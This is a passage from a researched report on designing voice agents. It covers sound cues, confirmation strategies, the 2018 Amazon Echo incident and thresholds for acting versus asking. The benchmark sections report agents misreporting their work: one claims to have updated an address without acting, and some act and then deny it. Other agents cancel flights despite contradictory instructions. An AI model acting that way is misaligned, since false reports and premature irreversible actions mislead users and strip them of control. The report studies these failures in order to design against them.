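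Giving every node its own sound would mean playing 19 values a second, which Alunno and Bientinesi consider more than anyone could tell apart. They therefore bring one group to the foreground for about 30 seconds at a time, while the others play in the background or fall silent. After each of the ten groups has been in the foreground, all of them play together for another 30 seconds, so a full cycle takes about five and a half minutes. Listeners can also choose which groups to hear.

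This design suits someone who wants a general sense of how busy the machine is, but is less suited to catching a sudden fault. The software averages each update with the previous one, which softens abrupt changes. It also scales processes and traffic against recent highs, taken from the last eight updates, or two minutes, in the published recordings. The same number of processes can therefore sound busy at one time and quiet at another. Alunno and Bientinesi say their aim is monitoring, not finding faults. They "believe" the result is intelligible and engaging but report no test with listeners, so nobody knows yet how much a person can learn from it.

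### Four sounds for the flight change

A small set of sounds could be enough for an agent moving the flight from Thursday to Friday. The set below is an illustration and has not been tested with listeners. It uses everyday sounds where suitable ones exist and earcons otherwise.

| State | Sound | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Working | A soft tick every few seconds | Which step the agent is on, and whether the user would want it |
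| Waiting for you | Two rising notes, repeated until the user answers | The question, and how long the Friday seat will stay available |
| About to spend | Coins dropping, shortly before the payment | The amount, who receives it, and whether it is refundable |
| Failed | A dull thud, repeated until the user responds | Which step failed, and what the agent had already done |

During the booking, the user would hear coins three times, for the $75 cancellation fee, the new seat and the hotel. The user expects to pay for the flight and may assume that all three sounds are for that. The $160 room would sound the same as the $40 fare difference. The four e-mails cost nothing, so the user would hear ticking when the agent sends them, although it can't take them back.

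The thud could also signal failures with very different consequences. If the agent fails to move a meeting, the user can fix it later, but if it fails after cancelling the Thursday seat and before buying the Friday one, the user has no flight.

More sounds would help only with kinds of events that the designer can foresee. For example, a fifth sound could mark irreversible actions, which would at least draw attention to the e-mails. Amounts are harder to convey, because there are a thousand whole-dollar amounts from $1 to $1,000 and Pollack's listeners could tell apart only about 150 sounds.

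An agent could instead play a separate earcon for each digit, and researchers have built menu sounds for the digits 0 to 4 this way. But if people recognized each digit as accurately as they recognized Brewster's menu positions, they would get all three digits of "160" right only about 54% of the time. Saying the number would be quicker and need no training. Names are even harder, because nobody can learn a sound in advance for every hotel, shop or person that an agent might pay.

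It therefore makes sense to get the user's attention with the sound and then give the details in words. After the sound of coins, the agent could say, "The hotel costs a hundred and sixty dollars and is non-refundable." At 150 words a minute, this takes a little over four seconds. The agent should then wait for an answer before it pays. It could leave out the sound for small payments the user has already approved, so that the user hears it only when there is something worth listening to.

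If the agent runs on a remote server and the connection drops, the server can't trigger the failure thud on the user's phone or glasses. The agent should therefore send the device a regular signal, and the device should play the thud if the signal stops. With a separate sound for a finished task, the user would never have to work out whether silence means the task succeeded.

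## Telephone agents: confirming requests and reporting progress

Telephone booking systems have to check what they heard with callers who have no training in read-backs. In the 1990s, some of these systems began to accept ordinary speech, such as enquiries about train times, but they often misheard it. Their designers worked out several ways to confirm a request without making the call too long. Voice agents in 2026 mishear less, but they use tools during the conversation, so they also have to tell the caller what they are doing and whether it worked.

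### Explicit and implicit confirmation

In explicit confirmation, the system asks a question such as "Friday, is that right?" and waits for the caller to answer before continuing. In implicit confirmation, the system includes what it understood in its next sentence, such as "What time on Friday?", and continues unless the caller objects.

*PARADISE*, a framework for evaluating spoken dialogue systems, illustrates two ways to confirm a request with a caller who wants to travel from Turin to Milan. One agent mishears the departure city and asks, "Do you want to go from Trento to Milano? Yes or No?" The caller says no, and the agent still has to find out the right city. Another agent mishears it as Merano and asks what time the caller wants to leave Merano. The caller answers that they want to leave from Turin in the evening, correcting the city and giving the time in one sentence.

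The example comes from Danieli and Gerbino's *Metrics for Evaluating Dialogue Strategies in a Spoken Language System*, which compared two such agents. The agent with explicit confirmation completed more transactions and needed fewer repairs, but its dialogues were about twice as long.

Implicit confirmation is harder for the caller than the Turin example suggests. The caller has to notice the wrong city while thinking about a departure time, and then decide whether to correct the city or answer the question. Litman, Hirschberg and Swerts note in *Corrections in Spoken Dialogue Systems* that callers become confused about how to respond when a system presents wrong information as if it were correct. Some callers will probably answer the question without correcting the city.

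A system can look for signs that it has misunderstood the caller. Krahmer, Swerts and Theune studied the positive and negative cues that people give after explicit and implicit questions, and argued that conversations would improve if systems detected these cues and changed their approach. *Dialogos*, a paper on an Italian telephone system, describes a simple version. The system treated any unexpected reply, such as a departure city in answer to a question about time, as a symptom of an earlier misunderstanding. In tests with inexperienced users, the designers judged that the software managing the dialogue made the system's answers 17% more appropriate.

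Even when a caller objects, the system may mishear the correction. Litman and colleagues report that people tend to speak differently after an error, for instance more slowly and loudly. This can help a human listener, but it led to further errors in the speech recognizers of the time.

### What it costs to confirm four details

Suppose a caller gives a departure city, a destination, a day and a time, and the system recognizes each correctly 90% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that all four are right is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. Without confirmation, roughly one booking in three would contain an error.

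If callers miss a share *m* of these errors, and every detail they correct is then right, the share of bookings that still have an error is 1 − (1 − 0.1*m*)⁴. The table below assumes that callers catch 95% of errors when the system asks about one detail at a time, 66% when it reads back all four together, and 50% under implicit confirmation. The 66% is the air traffic controllers' average from the 1990s tapes, and the other two rates are guesses. An exchange is one question from the system and the caller's reply.

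| Method | Exchanges if the system hears everything correctly | Bookings that still contain an error |
|---|---|---|
| No confirmation | 4 | 34% |
| Implicit confirmation | 4 | 19% |
| One joint read-back | 5 | 13% |
| One question per detail | 8 | 2% |

Calls average 0.4 errors each, so even if each correction takes two more exchanges, corrections add less than one exchange to a typical call. The doubling from four exchanges to eight matches what Danieli and Gerbino found.

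The joint read-back looks like the best option if callers can check four details at once. If they caught 95% of the errors, it would leave as few faulty bookings as separate questions and take three fewer exchanges. But four details are about as many as most people can hold in mind, and the caller has to compare each one with what they wanted. Two read-backs of two details each would take six exchanges and put less strain on memory.

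### Asking only when in doubt

A system can also ask fewer questions by checking only the details it is unsure of. Speech recognizers give each result a confidence score, an estimate of how likely the result is to be right. Latif, Sandu and colleagues (2026), in *Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers*, describe how telephone systems used this score to decide whether to accept, confirm or reject what they had heard. For example, a system might accept anything above 80%, ask "Did you say Friday?" between 40% and 80%, and ask the caller to repeat anything below 40%.

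In the booking with four details, suppose that 70% of details score above the upper threshold and that 98% of these are right. The other 30% are right 71% of the time, which keeps the overall accuracy at 90%. The system confirms only these doubtful details, so it asks an average of 1.2 extra questions per booking, for a total of 5.2 exchanges. If callers catch 95% of the errors they are asked about, about 7% of bookings will still contain an error. This error rate is better than that of the joint read-back in the table, which takes nearly the same number of exchanges.

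About three-quarters of the remaining errors are ones the system was confident about, so it never asked the caller about them. Raising the threshold would catch more of these errors, but the system would also ask more questions. The threshold also doesn't depend on how serious an error would be. A caller would want to be asked about a non-refundable hotel night even if the system were 98% sure it had heard the request correctly.

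Later systems kept a probability for each thing the caller might want, instead of only the best guess. Suppose the recognizer gives Monday 50%, Sunday 40% and Friday 10%. The system asks, "Monday?", and the caller says no. The system can then rule out Monday, rescale Sunday to 80% and Friday to 20%, and ask, "Sunday?" If it had stored only "Monday", it would have to start again. These systems chose between asking, confirming and acting by calculating which had the highest expected reward. The mathematical framework is called a partially observable Markov decision process, because the system can't observe what the caller wants and has to infer it from imperfect evidence.

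Latif and colleagues argue that designers of voice agents have largely abandoned these methods. In current designs, a language model takes in speech and produces an action directly, without an explicit record of its uncertainty about what was said. Such an agent can still ask for confirmation, but usually because it was instructed or trained to, not because it calculated that its uncertainty was high.

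### Confirming before a tool call

With older telephone systems, a caller could usually correct a misheard detail on the next turn, before it had any effect. An agent that calls tools during the conversation may already have acted on it. In the survey *Voice Agents*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) use "commitment boundary" for the point at which a provisional interpretation becomes a stored fact, a plan or a request that software can execute. They point out that this need not be when the caller stops talking. A caller who pauses has probably finished a sentence, but may still be making up their mind.

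Developers can train an agent to confirm before it crosses this boundary. *Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime* (Bao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese company Alibaba trained a voice model on simulated service desks. Each desk has a database, a set of tools and a written policy, and another language model plays the caller.

At one of these desks, callers can hold an airfare for 72 hours before they buy the ticket elsewhere. A simulated caller named Emily Carter asks to hold a refundable fare from San Francisco to Tokyo, and is scripted to say the flight number and date "almost in one breath". The agent must first check that seats remain, then read back the flight number, date, fare type, price and the day the hold expires. It must get her explicit confirmation before it places the hold, and afterwards tell her the reference number and expiry date.

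Automatic checks then compare the database with the expected result and reject any other changes. The database entry must be correct regardless of the language model's reply, and confirmation is required even when the entry is correct.

Unlike an ordinary read-back, this one includes two facts that were not in Emily's request, the price and the expiry date. But it puts five details in one message, more than the three topics that Prinzo and colleagues recommend for pilots. Under the script, Emily also confirms the details if the agent reads them back, so the exercise can teach the model to ask but doesn't show whether a person would notice a wrong date.

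### What to say while a tool is running

Tool calls take time, and on the telephone the caller can't see that anything is happening. In a test with simulated car controls, a prototype by Bao and colleagues took 1.6 seconds on average for short requests and 43 seconds for multi-step ones, although the second figure comes from only six requests. Most callers would start to wonder whether the call had dropped long before 43 seconds.

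Before calling a tool, the Qwen model may therefore say briefly that it is starting work. In training, every turn with a tool call carries a label that makes this acknowledgement required, optional or disallowed. Developers can state a general rule, such as acknowledging only the first call, and the training software converts it into a label for each of these turns. Under that rule, if an agent searched five times for Friday flights, the caller would hear "I'll check the Friday flights" only once.

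An automatic evaluator checks the acknowledgement's placement and length, whether it repeats an earlier one, and whether it is in the caller's language. The model loses reward for premature promises, repeated filler and needless technical detail. It must not claim success before the task is complete.

*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of voice agents on customer-service tasks, gives an example of why this ban is necessary. One agent said, "I've updated your shipping address" without having called any tool. On a website, the customer could have seen the old address still on the page, but a caller can rely only on what the agent says. An OpenAI guide to evaluation likewise includes a test in which an agent booking a restaurant table should not book the wrong day, book twice or confirm the reservation before the booking is complete.

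Listeners may also miss the difference between a plan and a result. "I'll cancel your seat" and "I've cancelled your seat" sound much alike, especially on a poor line, but in the first case the caller can still object. An agent could make the difference easier to hear by starting with a phrase such as "Not cancelled yet" or "That's done".

The training seems to reduce idle talk. Bao and colleagues tested the model on Full-Duplex-Bench v3, a set of 100 recordings in which people ask for tasks with natural hesitations and corrections. ("Full duplex" means the agent can listen and speak at the same time.) The filler rate fell from 76% in the previous version of the model to 30% in the new one. But the share of tasks completed on the first attempt also fell slightly, from 57% to 54%, so a quieter agent is not necessarily more accurate.

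Bao and colleagues also distinguish a learned habit from a permission that the surrounding software enforces. A model that has learned to request confirmation before paying may occasionally fail to do so. If the payment tool can't run until the software has recorded a confirmation, the caller is still protected, unless the software mistakes some other remark for a yes.

### Work that continues in the background

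Some agents now keep talking while another model does the work. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) describes a voice model that can do this by passing reasoning and tool calls to a second model, such as GPT-6 Astra. The caller can ask about baggage allowances while the agent looks for a seat. This removes the long silence, but the caller can more easily lose track of what the agent has started, finished or only promised to do.

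*Jarvis* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes software that records which results have been delivered to the caller. It counts a result as delivered only after the device reports that it has played the whole answer. If the caller interrupts a weather forecast after three words, the software keeps the forecast so the caller can ask for it again. Without this record, the agent would carry on as if the caller had heard the forecast.

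The record also helps prevent silent failures. Wang and colleagues compared *Jarvis* with Qwen Audio Agent, an open system for the same purpose, on the 100 recordings of Full-Duplex-Bench v3. Both systems used the same voice model and the same background model. *Jarvis* responded audibly in 97 of the recordings, and Qwen Audio Agent in 68.

*Jarvis* distinguishes between "stop talking", which silences the voice while the work goes on, and "cancel that", which ends the task. This makes sense for a weather report, but someone who hears "I'm booking the hotel" and shouts "Stop!" almost certainly means the booking. If the agent only goes silent, the user may conclude that the booking has stopped too. It is safer to pause any action that is hard to undo and ask, "Should I cancel the hotel?"

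### Acting before the caller has finished

Agents can also save time by calling a tool while the caller is still speaking. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Heard Enough to Act*, trained a model to recognize the earliest point at which it has heard enough to make the call. The model receives audio in 0.6-second pieces. After each piece that contains speech, it decides whether to wait, call a tool, report that a tool is probably needed but details are missing, or hold back because it has already made the call.

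The team trained it on nearly 27,000 synthetic dialogues, each marked at the point where the caller had given every detail the tool required. Correct tool calls started 1.8 to 2.0 seconds earlier on average than in a system that waits for the caller to finish. This average somewhat overstates the typical gain, because most of the gain came from a minority of long sentences. About half of the correct tool calls came only in the last piece of the caller's turn.

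The model also made many unnecessary tool calls. In the better of two versions, 59% of the turns in which it called a tool did not require a call. The figure was even higher for the system that waited, at 67%, so haste is not the only cause. But that system called a tool in 89% of the turns that required it, compared with only about 60% for the model that acted early. Unnecessary calls do more harm when the tool makes payments than when it runs searches, because they waste the caller's money rather than a little computing time.

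Callers who correct themselves are a particular risk because the agent may act before it hears the correction. *Voice Agents under Acoustic Stress* (2026) gives the example of a caller who wants a parcel sent to 15 Oak Street and says "fifty, sorry, fifteen". The agent may place the order after "fifty" and send it to the wrong house, even if it understands the correction a second later. Background noise makes this more likely because it can hide the "sorry" and make the request seem complete.

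Training on finished dialogues does not fully solve this. When a caller in Peng's data replaced a detail, the software that prepared the data corrected the detail or moved the point marked for acting to later in the call. In the Oak Street example, the right moment to act would be after "fifteen", but that is clear only from the whole recording, and an agent on the call has heard only "fifty". At best, it can tell from the caller's tone or wording that more may follow.

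An agent should therefore treat actions differently depending on how easily it can undo them. When a user says, "Move my Thursday flight to Friday", the agent can look up seats as soon as it hears "Friday". If the user then says, "sorry, Saturday", the agent discards the results and searches again. It should not cancel the Thursday seat until the user has finished and confirmed the change. Latif and colleagues recommend delaying irreversible actions in this way. The user still gets most of the benefit of an early start because the search results are ready sooner, and the confirmation gives them another chance to correct the day.

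Callers may also correct a request after the agent has started a longer task. *Jarvis* gives each task a version number and creates a new version when the caller changes something. Before the agent carries out a planned action, the software compares the current conversation with the one the agent based its plan on. If the caller has since corrected an order number, for example, the software blocks the old plan and the agent has to plan again. This check can stop a payment before it is made, but it can't reverse one already made.

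Wang and colleagues also bring back the confidence threshold of the old telephone systems, but apply it to the meaning of a request rather than its words. Suppose the agent is building a computer game and planning snacks, and the caller says, "Make it sixty dollars." A separate model estimates the probability that the request refers to each task. If no option reaches 80%, the software leaves both tasks unchanged, and the agent either answers the caller or asks what they meant.

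### How often voice agents complete a task

Ray and colleagues measured how much worse agents perform by voice than by text. They used 278 simulated customer-service tasks, such as exchanging a product, changing a flight or sorting out a telephone contract. A language model played the caller and spoke with a synthetic voice. An agent passed if it left the database in the right state and gave the caller the required information.

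| Agent | Tasks completed with clean audio | With noise, accents and interruptions |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 51% | 38% |
| OpenAI | 49% | 35% |
| Google | 31% | 26% |

OpenAI's GPT-5 completed 85% of the same tasks by text. Part of the difference was due to GPT-5 reasoning before it answered. GPT-4.1, a text model that doesn't do this, completed 54%, barely more than the best voice agent with clean audio.

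The gap has since nearly closed. Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, reports in its post *𝜏-voice* that the best voice score rose from 30% for a model released in August 2025 to 67% for one from April 2026. Wang and colleagues report that GPT-Live-1 with GPT-6 Astra in the background had reached 82% by October.

*Jarvis* scored 69% with a much smaller voice model. When Wang and colleagues replaced Qwen Audio Agent with *Jarvis* and changed nothing else, the number of completed tasks rose from 29 to 192. With two other voice models, it rose only from 29 to 38 and from 2 to 33, so good coordination helps much more with some models than with others.

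On τ-Voice 2.0, a revised version of the benchmark, Phonic 1 scores 79.9%, GPT-Live-1 with Astra 74.5% and Grok Voice 3.0 71.6%, according to Artificial Analysis' ranking of speech models, *语音到语音 AI 模型与服务商排行榜*. In a separate test, people used these agents for simple everyday jobs such as booking a dental appointment. Grok Voice 3.0 made the correct final tool call in 94.8% of the conversations that counted, so about one in 20 ended with a wrong action or none.

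Confirmation could prevent only some of the failures. Ray and colleagues examined 91 failed conversations with the earlier agents and blamed the agent for 77 of them. In 26 of the 77, the agent misheard something. Names and e-mail addresses caused particular trouble, even when the caller spelled them out. Reading the details back to the caller might have exposed many of these errors.

In another 29, the agent reasoned incorrectly, such as by misapplying a rule. The caller would learn of such a mistake only if the agent also said what it was going to do. In 12 more, the agent made something up, as with the shipping address. The newer agents complete far more tasks and may fail for different reasons.

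These benchmarks also show little about oversight. Ray and colleagues' simulated caller receives the agent's words as text, has a perfect memory and is more patient than a real caller. It can therefore check five details as easily as two, and an agent is not penalized for reading back all five at once. To measure how often people catch errors, researchers could have agents occasionally read back a wrong date to human callers and count how many callers object before the booking goes through.

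## The Amazon Echo that took background talk for a yes

A telephone agent can usually assume that the caller is talking to it. A microphone in a living room or on a pair of glasses also picks up private conversations, television and people thinking aloud, so an agent using one has to judge addressedness, meaning whether the speaker is talking to it. In May 2018 an Amazon Echo, a smart speaker that runs the voice assistant Alexa, misjudged this and sent a recording of a couple's conversation to an acquaintance, even though, by Amazon's account, Alexa had asked for confirmation first.

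### What happened in Portland

The couple lived in Portland, Oregon. KIRO 7's *Woman says her Amazon device recorded private conversation* (2018) quotes the wife, who gave only her first name, Danielle. One of her husband's employees phoned from Seattle and told the couple to unplug their Alexa devices because they were being hacked. Her husband didn't believe him until the employee mentioned their conversation about hardwood floors.

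It was not a hack. Amazon's statement to KIRO 7 describes four mistakes in a row:

| What the software thought it heard | What Alexa did next |
|---|---|
| "Alexa", the word that wakes the device | Listened for a request |
| A request to send a message | Asked, "To whom?" |
| A name from the contact list | Asked, "[contact name], right?" |
| "Right" | Sent the recording |

According to Amazon, Alexa therefore spoke twice before sending anything, but Danielle told KIRO 7 that the device gave no audible warning. Both accounts could be true if the couple were talking over the questions or had turned the volume down. CNN's *How An Alexa Speaker Recorded, Shared A Private Conversation* (2018) notes that nobody knows which. A coloured ring on the speaker also lights up when the device is active, but only someone looking at it would notice.

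Even a person who heard the questions might not have understood what was about to happen, because neither question says that Alexa is about to send a recording. CNN adds that the Echo confirms a name only when several contacts have the same or similar names. The confirmation question was therefore about who should get the message, and Alexa never asked whether to send it.

In a letter to two US senators that July, Amazon (2018) wrote that Alexa confirms important actions, such as sending a message, before taking them. It also argued that customers normally hear at once when Alexa has misunderstood them, for instance when it sets a timer for 13 minutes instead of 30. That is plausible for someone waiting for a reply to a request, but the couple in Portland had not asked for anything, so they had no reason to listen.

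Amazon knew of fewer than ten complaints about Alexa mistaking a conversation for a request to send a message, while customers spoke to Alexa billions of times a month. The true number of cases may be higher, since senders find out only if the recipient tells them or they check their message history. GigaLaw's *Senators Question Amazon About Echo-Recording Incident* quotes the senators' separate concern that the device "performed precisely how it was designed".

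### Why the confirmation failed

Asking for confirmation works when the answer is likely to expose a mistake in the request. In Portland, the request and the approval came from the same conversation, through the same microphone and speech recognizer, so whatever made the software mistake the couple's talk for a request could also make it mistake their talk for a yes.

This also makes the chain of events less improbable than it looks. The mistakes were not independent, because once the device was awake, the couple kept talking and the software searched what they said for a command, a name and an answer. Four independent mistakes with a 1% chance each would coincide only once in 100 million times. Amazon's servers check the wake word a second time with more powerful software, but they analyse the same audio, so a word that sounds enough like "Alexa" can pass both checks.

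Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate how much a heard "yes" is worth. It multiplies the odds that someone is addressing the device by the following ratio:

*chance of hearing "yes" if someone is addressing it ÷ chance of hearing "yes" in background talk*

Suppose the odds are even to begin with, and that the software hears a "yes" 95% of the time when someone really is answering. If background talk produces a false yes 5% of the time, the ratio is 19, and the probability rises from 50% to 95%. If background talk produces one 30% of the time, the ratio is only about 3.2, and the probability rises to 76%. The result is much worse if the device had little reason to think that anyone was addressing it:

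| False yes from background talk | Starting from 50% | Starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of the time | 95% | 68% |
| 30% of the time | 76% | 26% |

These rates are illustrative, but people say "right", "yeah" and "okay" all the time in ordinary conversation.

Asking a second time helps little if the same conversation is still going on. Suppose background talk that has produced one false yes produces another 90% of the time. In the 30% case, a second yes raises the probability only from 76% to 77%.

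A better design would require an answer that background talk rarely produces. If the user had to say "Alexa, send it", and this cut false approvals to 1%, the same 50% chance would rise to 99%. Some Echo devices also have a button on top, which the user could press to approve without relying on the microphone. The question should also state the action, as in "I'm about to send a recording of this conversation to your colleague. Should I?" The couple would have been more likely to notice that than "To whom?"

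### How well systems recognize speech meant for someone else

False activations are still a problem. Saraswat, Neelagiri and Yadav (2026), in *Not All Speech Is Intent*, point out that a line of television dialogue can wake an assistant and produce a clean, valid transcript whose words don't reveal the mistake. They tested a filter in which a language model used the transcript, the sound and the state of the device to judge whether each activation was intentional. The test covered 3,667 interactions with a commercial voice assistant, of which 1,309 were accidental.

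When the filter blocked only activations it rated at least 90% likely to be accidental, it stopped 25% of accidental activations. Adding a memory of its earlier mistakes raised that to 41%. Without the memory, lowering the threshold to 85% raised it to 55%, but the filter then also blocked 21% of genuine requests made in difficult conditions such as background noise, up from 11%.

The memory learns from what users do next, such as saying "stop" or repeating a command. This can prevent the same mistake next time, but it can't recall a message the assistant has already sent. Saraswat and colleagues also warn that silence may mean the user has lost interest, is satisfied or is just pausing.

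The error rate also depends on the room. *Selective Attention System (SAS)* (2026) describes a detector that judges whether speech is addressed to the device from its sound, without using the words. With a television on, its false-trigger rate rose from 2.1% to 7.8%, most often because a character on screen asked a question. An agent that assumes the same false-yes rate in every room will be overconfident in noisy ones.

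Newer models take in audio directly, so they could in principle use the speaker's voice and distance as well as the words. *Do Audio LLMs Listen Before They Act?* (Zhang, Hu and Sun, 2026) tests whether they do, using 400 pairs of synthetic recordings. In each recording, one voice starts a conversation with the agent, and then a command follows. The command is worded identically in both recordings of a pair, but in one it comes from the same voice close by, and in the other it comes from a different voice further away, after a pause of 0.6 seconds. The agent should obey only the person who started the conversation.

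Step-Audio-R1.1 chose the right tool for 96% of the legitimate commands but stayed silent for only 1% of the bystanders' commands. Of the six models, Kimi-Audio-7B stayed silent for the most bystanders' commands, 14%, but it chose the right tool for only 53% of the legitimate ones. In other recordings, people talked to themselves, for example while planning or being sarcastic. Gemini-3.8-flash correctly stayed silent for 69% of these, compared with 7% of bystanders' commands, so it seems to use the wording more than the voice.

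Training helps a great deal. After training on 320 of the pairs, a version of Qwen3-Omni ignored 91% of the bystander's commands in the other 80 and still chose the right tool for every legitimate one. However, the same eight voices and ten tools appeared in both sets. The model also learned to use distance as a cue, and ignored 60% of commands from the right person when they sounded far away. Zhang and colleagues count this as correct because their rule for wearable devices accepts only nearby commands, but it would be a fault on a kitchen speaker.

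### When to act and when to ask

Since no detector is perfect, an agent needs a rule for acting on uncertain evidence. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* describes LookOut, a Microsoft program from the 1990s that read an open e-mail and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. LookOut did nothing if the probability was below one threshold, went ahead if it was above a higher one, and asked the user if it was in between. Users could set both thresholds. LookOut did not treat a lack of response as consent. If nobody answered, it waited a while, made an apologetic gesture and disappeared.

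Latif and colleagues adapt this kind of rule to voice agents that use tools. Their agent can act, wait for more speech, ask a question or stay silent. Let *p* be the probability that the proposed action is what an authorized user wants. A correct action brings a gain *G*, a wrong one costs *C*, and a question costs the user effort *k*. The average value of each choice is then:

- Acting: *pG* − (1 − *p*)*C*
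- Asking: *G* − *k*, if the answer always settles the matter

Acting is at least as good as asking when (1 − *p*)(*G* + *C*) ≤ *k*, which means that:

*p* ≥ 1 − *k*/(*G* + *C*)

Latif and colleagues set the gain at 1 and the penalty for asking a question at 0.3. For a reversible action with a failure penalty of 1, the threshold is 1 − 0.3/2, or 0.85. For an irreversible action with a failure penalty of 10, it is 1 − 0.3/11, or about 0.97. An agent that is 90% sure should therefore read out the weather without asking, but ask before placing an order.

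The same formula works in dollars. In the flight example, suppose booking a hotel room the user wants saves them $20 worth of effort, answering a question takes $1 worth of effort, and an unwanted room costs $160. The agent would have to be 99.4% sure that the user wants the room before booking it without asking.

Questions sometimes fail because people mishear them, answer vaguely or walk away. If only 80% succeed, the agent stays silent after the rest, and each missed request counts as a loss of 0.5, then the thresholds fall to 0.70 and about 0.95. The agent should act on weaker evidence because asking is less useful, although the change is small for actions that would do more harm if mistaken.

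### Why 95% confidence three times over is not enough

*p* is the probability that the speaker was addressing the agent, had the authority to request the action, and said what the agent thinks they said. If the agent is 95% sure of each and the three are independent, *p* is 0.95³, or about 0.86. This is just above the 0.85 threshold for a reversible action but far below 0.97.

If the three conditions aren't independent, the exact figure depends on how much the possible errors overlap. It can't exceed 95%, because all three conditions together can't be more likely than any one of them, and it can't be lower than 85%. Even at 95%, the agent should therefore ask before taking the irreversible action.

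A speech recognizer's confidence score measures only how likely the words are to be right. Even with a perfect transcript of the conversation in Portland, the software could not have determined that it should ignore the couple without judging whom they were talking to. Checking who was speaking would probably not have helped either, because the couple owned the device.

### When silence is better than a question

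The agent should ask a question only if someone is likely enough to be talking to it. Let *a* be the probability that someone is, and *M* the loss from ignoring a genuine request. Asking is worth *aG* − *k* on average, and silence is worth −*aM*, so the agent should ask only if *a* is greater than *k*/(*G* + *M*). With a gain *G* of 1, a question penalty *k* of 0.3 and a missed-request loss *M* of 0.5, this threshold is 20%. Latif and colleagues recommend a higher threshold in practice, because interrupting other people's conversations is a social nuisance.

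The Portland incident suggests a stronger reason for a higher bar. The model assumes that a question wastes only effort when nobody is addressing the agent, but in Portland the question drew a false yes that led to the mistake. If the agent mistakes background talk for a yes a share *f* of the time, asking when nobody is addressing it also adds an average loss of *fC*. The bar, below which the agent should say nothing, then becomes (*k* + *fC*)/(*G* + *M* + *fC*). For an irreversible action where *C* is 10, it rises from 20% to 40% if false yeses occur 5% of the time, and to 73% if they occur 30% of the time.

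Waiting makes sense when a little more speech could change the agent's decision. The agent weighs the expected benefit of listening a moment longer against the downside of the delay.

### Tests in simulation and on recorded audio

Latif and colleagues first tested these ideas in simulations with 200,000 episodes. When the agent relied only on its confidence in the words, 14% of episodes ended in a wrong action. Adding evidence about who was speaking, and to whom, cut this to 1.4%. In a separate simulation of people who correct themselves, an agent that didn't wait acted on the wrong words in 39% of the high-risk requests that contained a correction. Waiting for the end of high-risk requests reduced this to 2.4% and added an average delay of 0.44 seconds. These results depend on the simulations' assumptions, such as that 70% of the speech is addressed to the agent.

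The tests on real recordings are better evidence. They used 582 clips of side talk (speech meant for someone else) and 500 valid requests from WearVox, a set of recordings made with smart glasses. The team tuned the systems on 30% of the clips and tested them on the rest. They estimated addressedness by asking the audio model Qwen2-Audio whether the speech was directed at the assistant and taking the probability it gave to "yes". A separate program, which they call a gate, combined this probability with the confidence in the words and the risk of the action.

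| System | Side talk acted on | Valid requests served | Clips answered with a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model acts directly | 41% | 88% | 0% |
| Gate using only confidence in the words | 37% | 79% | 25% |
| Model with the best prompt | 19% | 85% | 0% |
| Gate using addressedness and risk | 8% | 85% | 33% |
| The same gate with a separate detector and several microphones | 4% | 86% | 30% |

The gates that used the model's own estimate of whether speech was addressed to the assistant acted on 7–10% of side talk and served 83–85% of valid requests. How they combined the evidence made little difference. But when the same model worked from a transcript instead of the audio, the gate acted on 22% of side talk rather than 8%, because people often use the same words with each other as with an assistant.

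The headline figure for requests served holds only if every question the gate asks gets a useful answer. If only 80% do, the gate serves 79% of valid requests, fewer than the prompted model. The gate also asked questions in more than a third of the side-talk clips, so it would often interrupt people who were talking to each other.

The recordings contain no answers to these questions, and the scoring counts each one as an interruption that never leads to an action. At a false-yes rate of 5%, the gate would act on nearly 10% of side talk instead of 8%. At 30%, it would act on 18% or 19% and lose almost all of its advantage over the prompted model. A gate's protection therefore depends on how it obtains approval as well as when it asks.

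The models in these tests were also fairly small, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, and none was a commercial system. Larger models may be better at judging whether someone is speaking to them.

### When costs and probabilities are only guesses

Latif and colleagues acknowledge two obstacles to knowing these numbers. A designer can't say exactly how bad it is to send a private conversation to a colleague, and a model's stated confidence often differs from how often it is right.

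Misjudging the penalty for an error matters less than misjudging its probability. If the penalty is 20 rather than 5, the confidence needed to act without asking rises only from 95% to 98.6%. But suppose an agent reports 98% confidence and is right only 90% of the time. When the penalty is 10, it will act without asking and get an average result of −0.1, whereas asking would have been worth 0.7.

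The team's preferred gate uses rules with terms such as "low" and "high" instead of exact numbers. For example, the agent should ask a question if the speech is clearly addressed to it but the wording is doubtful and the risk is high. In simulation, hand-written rules of this kind did worse than every other gate until the team tuned them on data. However, one automatic tuning method produced an agent that never acted and asked a question 78% of the time.

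A designer may not need the numbers for serious actions. When the simulated actions fell into only two classes of risk, the best policy was to confirm every high-risk action. This policy still relied on evidence about who was speaking and to whom, and the simulation did not include false yeses.

### Agents that act before they see a reason to stop

An agent can also hear a request correctly and still act when it shouldn't. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with written instructions, using 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software. The agent should go ahead with one version of each task. The other version has a single change, such as a missing detail, a contradiction or a broken tool, that should make it refuse or ask. An agent scores on a pair only if it handles both versions correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses gets 0%.

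The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right. On average, the models handled 81% of the tasks they should have carried out but only 59% of those they should have declined. They were no more careful with tasks that would change something than with tasks that only involved reporting information. Newer Claude and Gemini models declined more reliably than their predecessors, while newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models were better at acting but worse at declining. The models date from May 2026 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

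In 74% of the failures where the problem emerged only during the task, the agent had already received a tool result that revealed the problem but ignored it. In one task, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. In 2.6% of the runs where an agent should have declined, it acted and then claimed that it had not.

Better evidence about whether speech was meant for the agent would not prevent the cancelled flight, because the instruction came from the right person and the agent understood it correctly. The agent has to look for problems before it does anything irreversible. Here, it should find a Friday seat, and hold it if the airline allows, before asking to cancel the Thursday one.

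## Saying how sure the agent is

The user has to judge how far to trust an agent, whether it asks a question or goes ahead and announces what it is doing. The agent can help with a phrase such as "I'm fairly sure" or "I'm 80% sure". This takes about a second, but it works only if the listener understands the phrase as intended and the agent is right about as often as it claims.

### What the agent is unsure about

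An agent that is moving a flight from Thursday to Friday may have doubts about what it heard, what the user wants or whether the booking will work:

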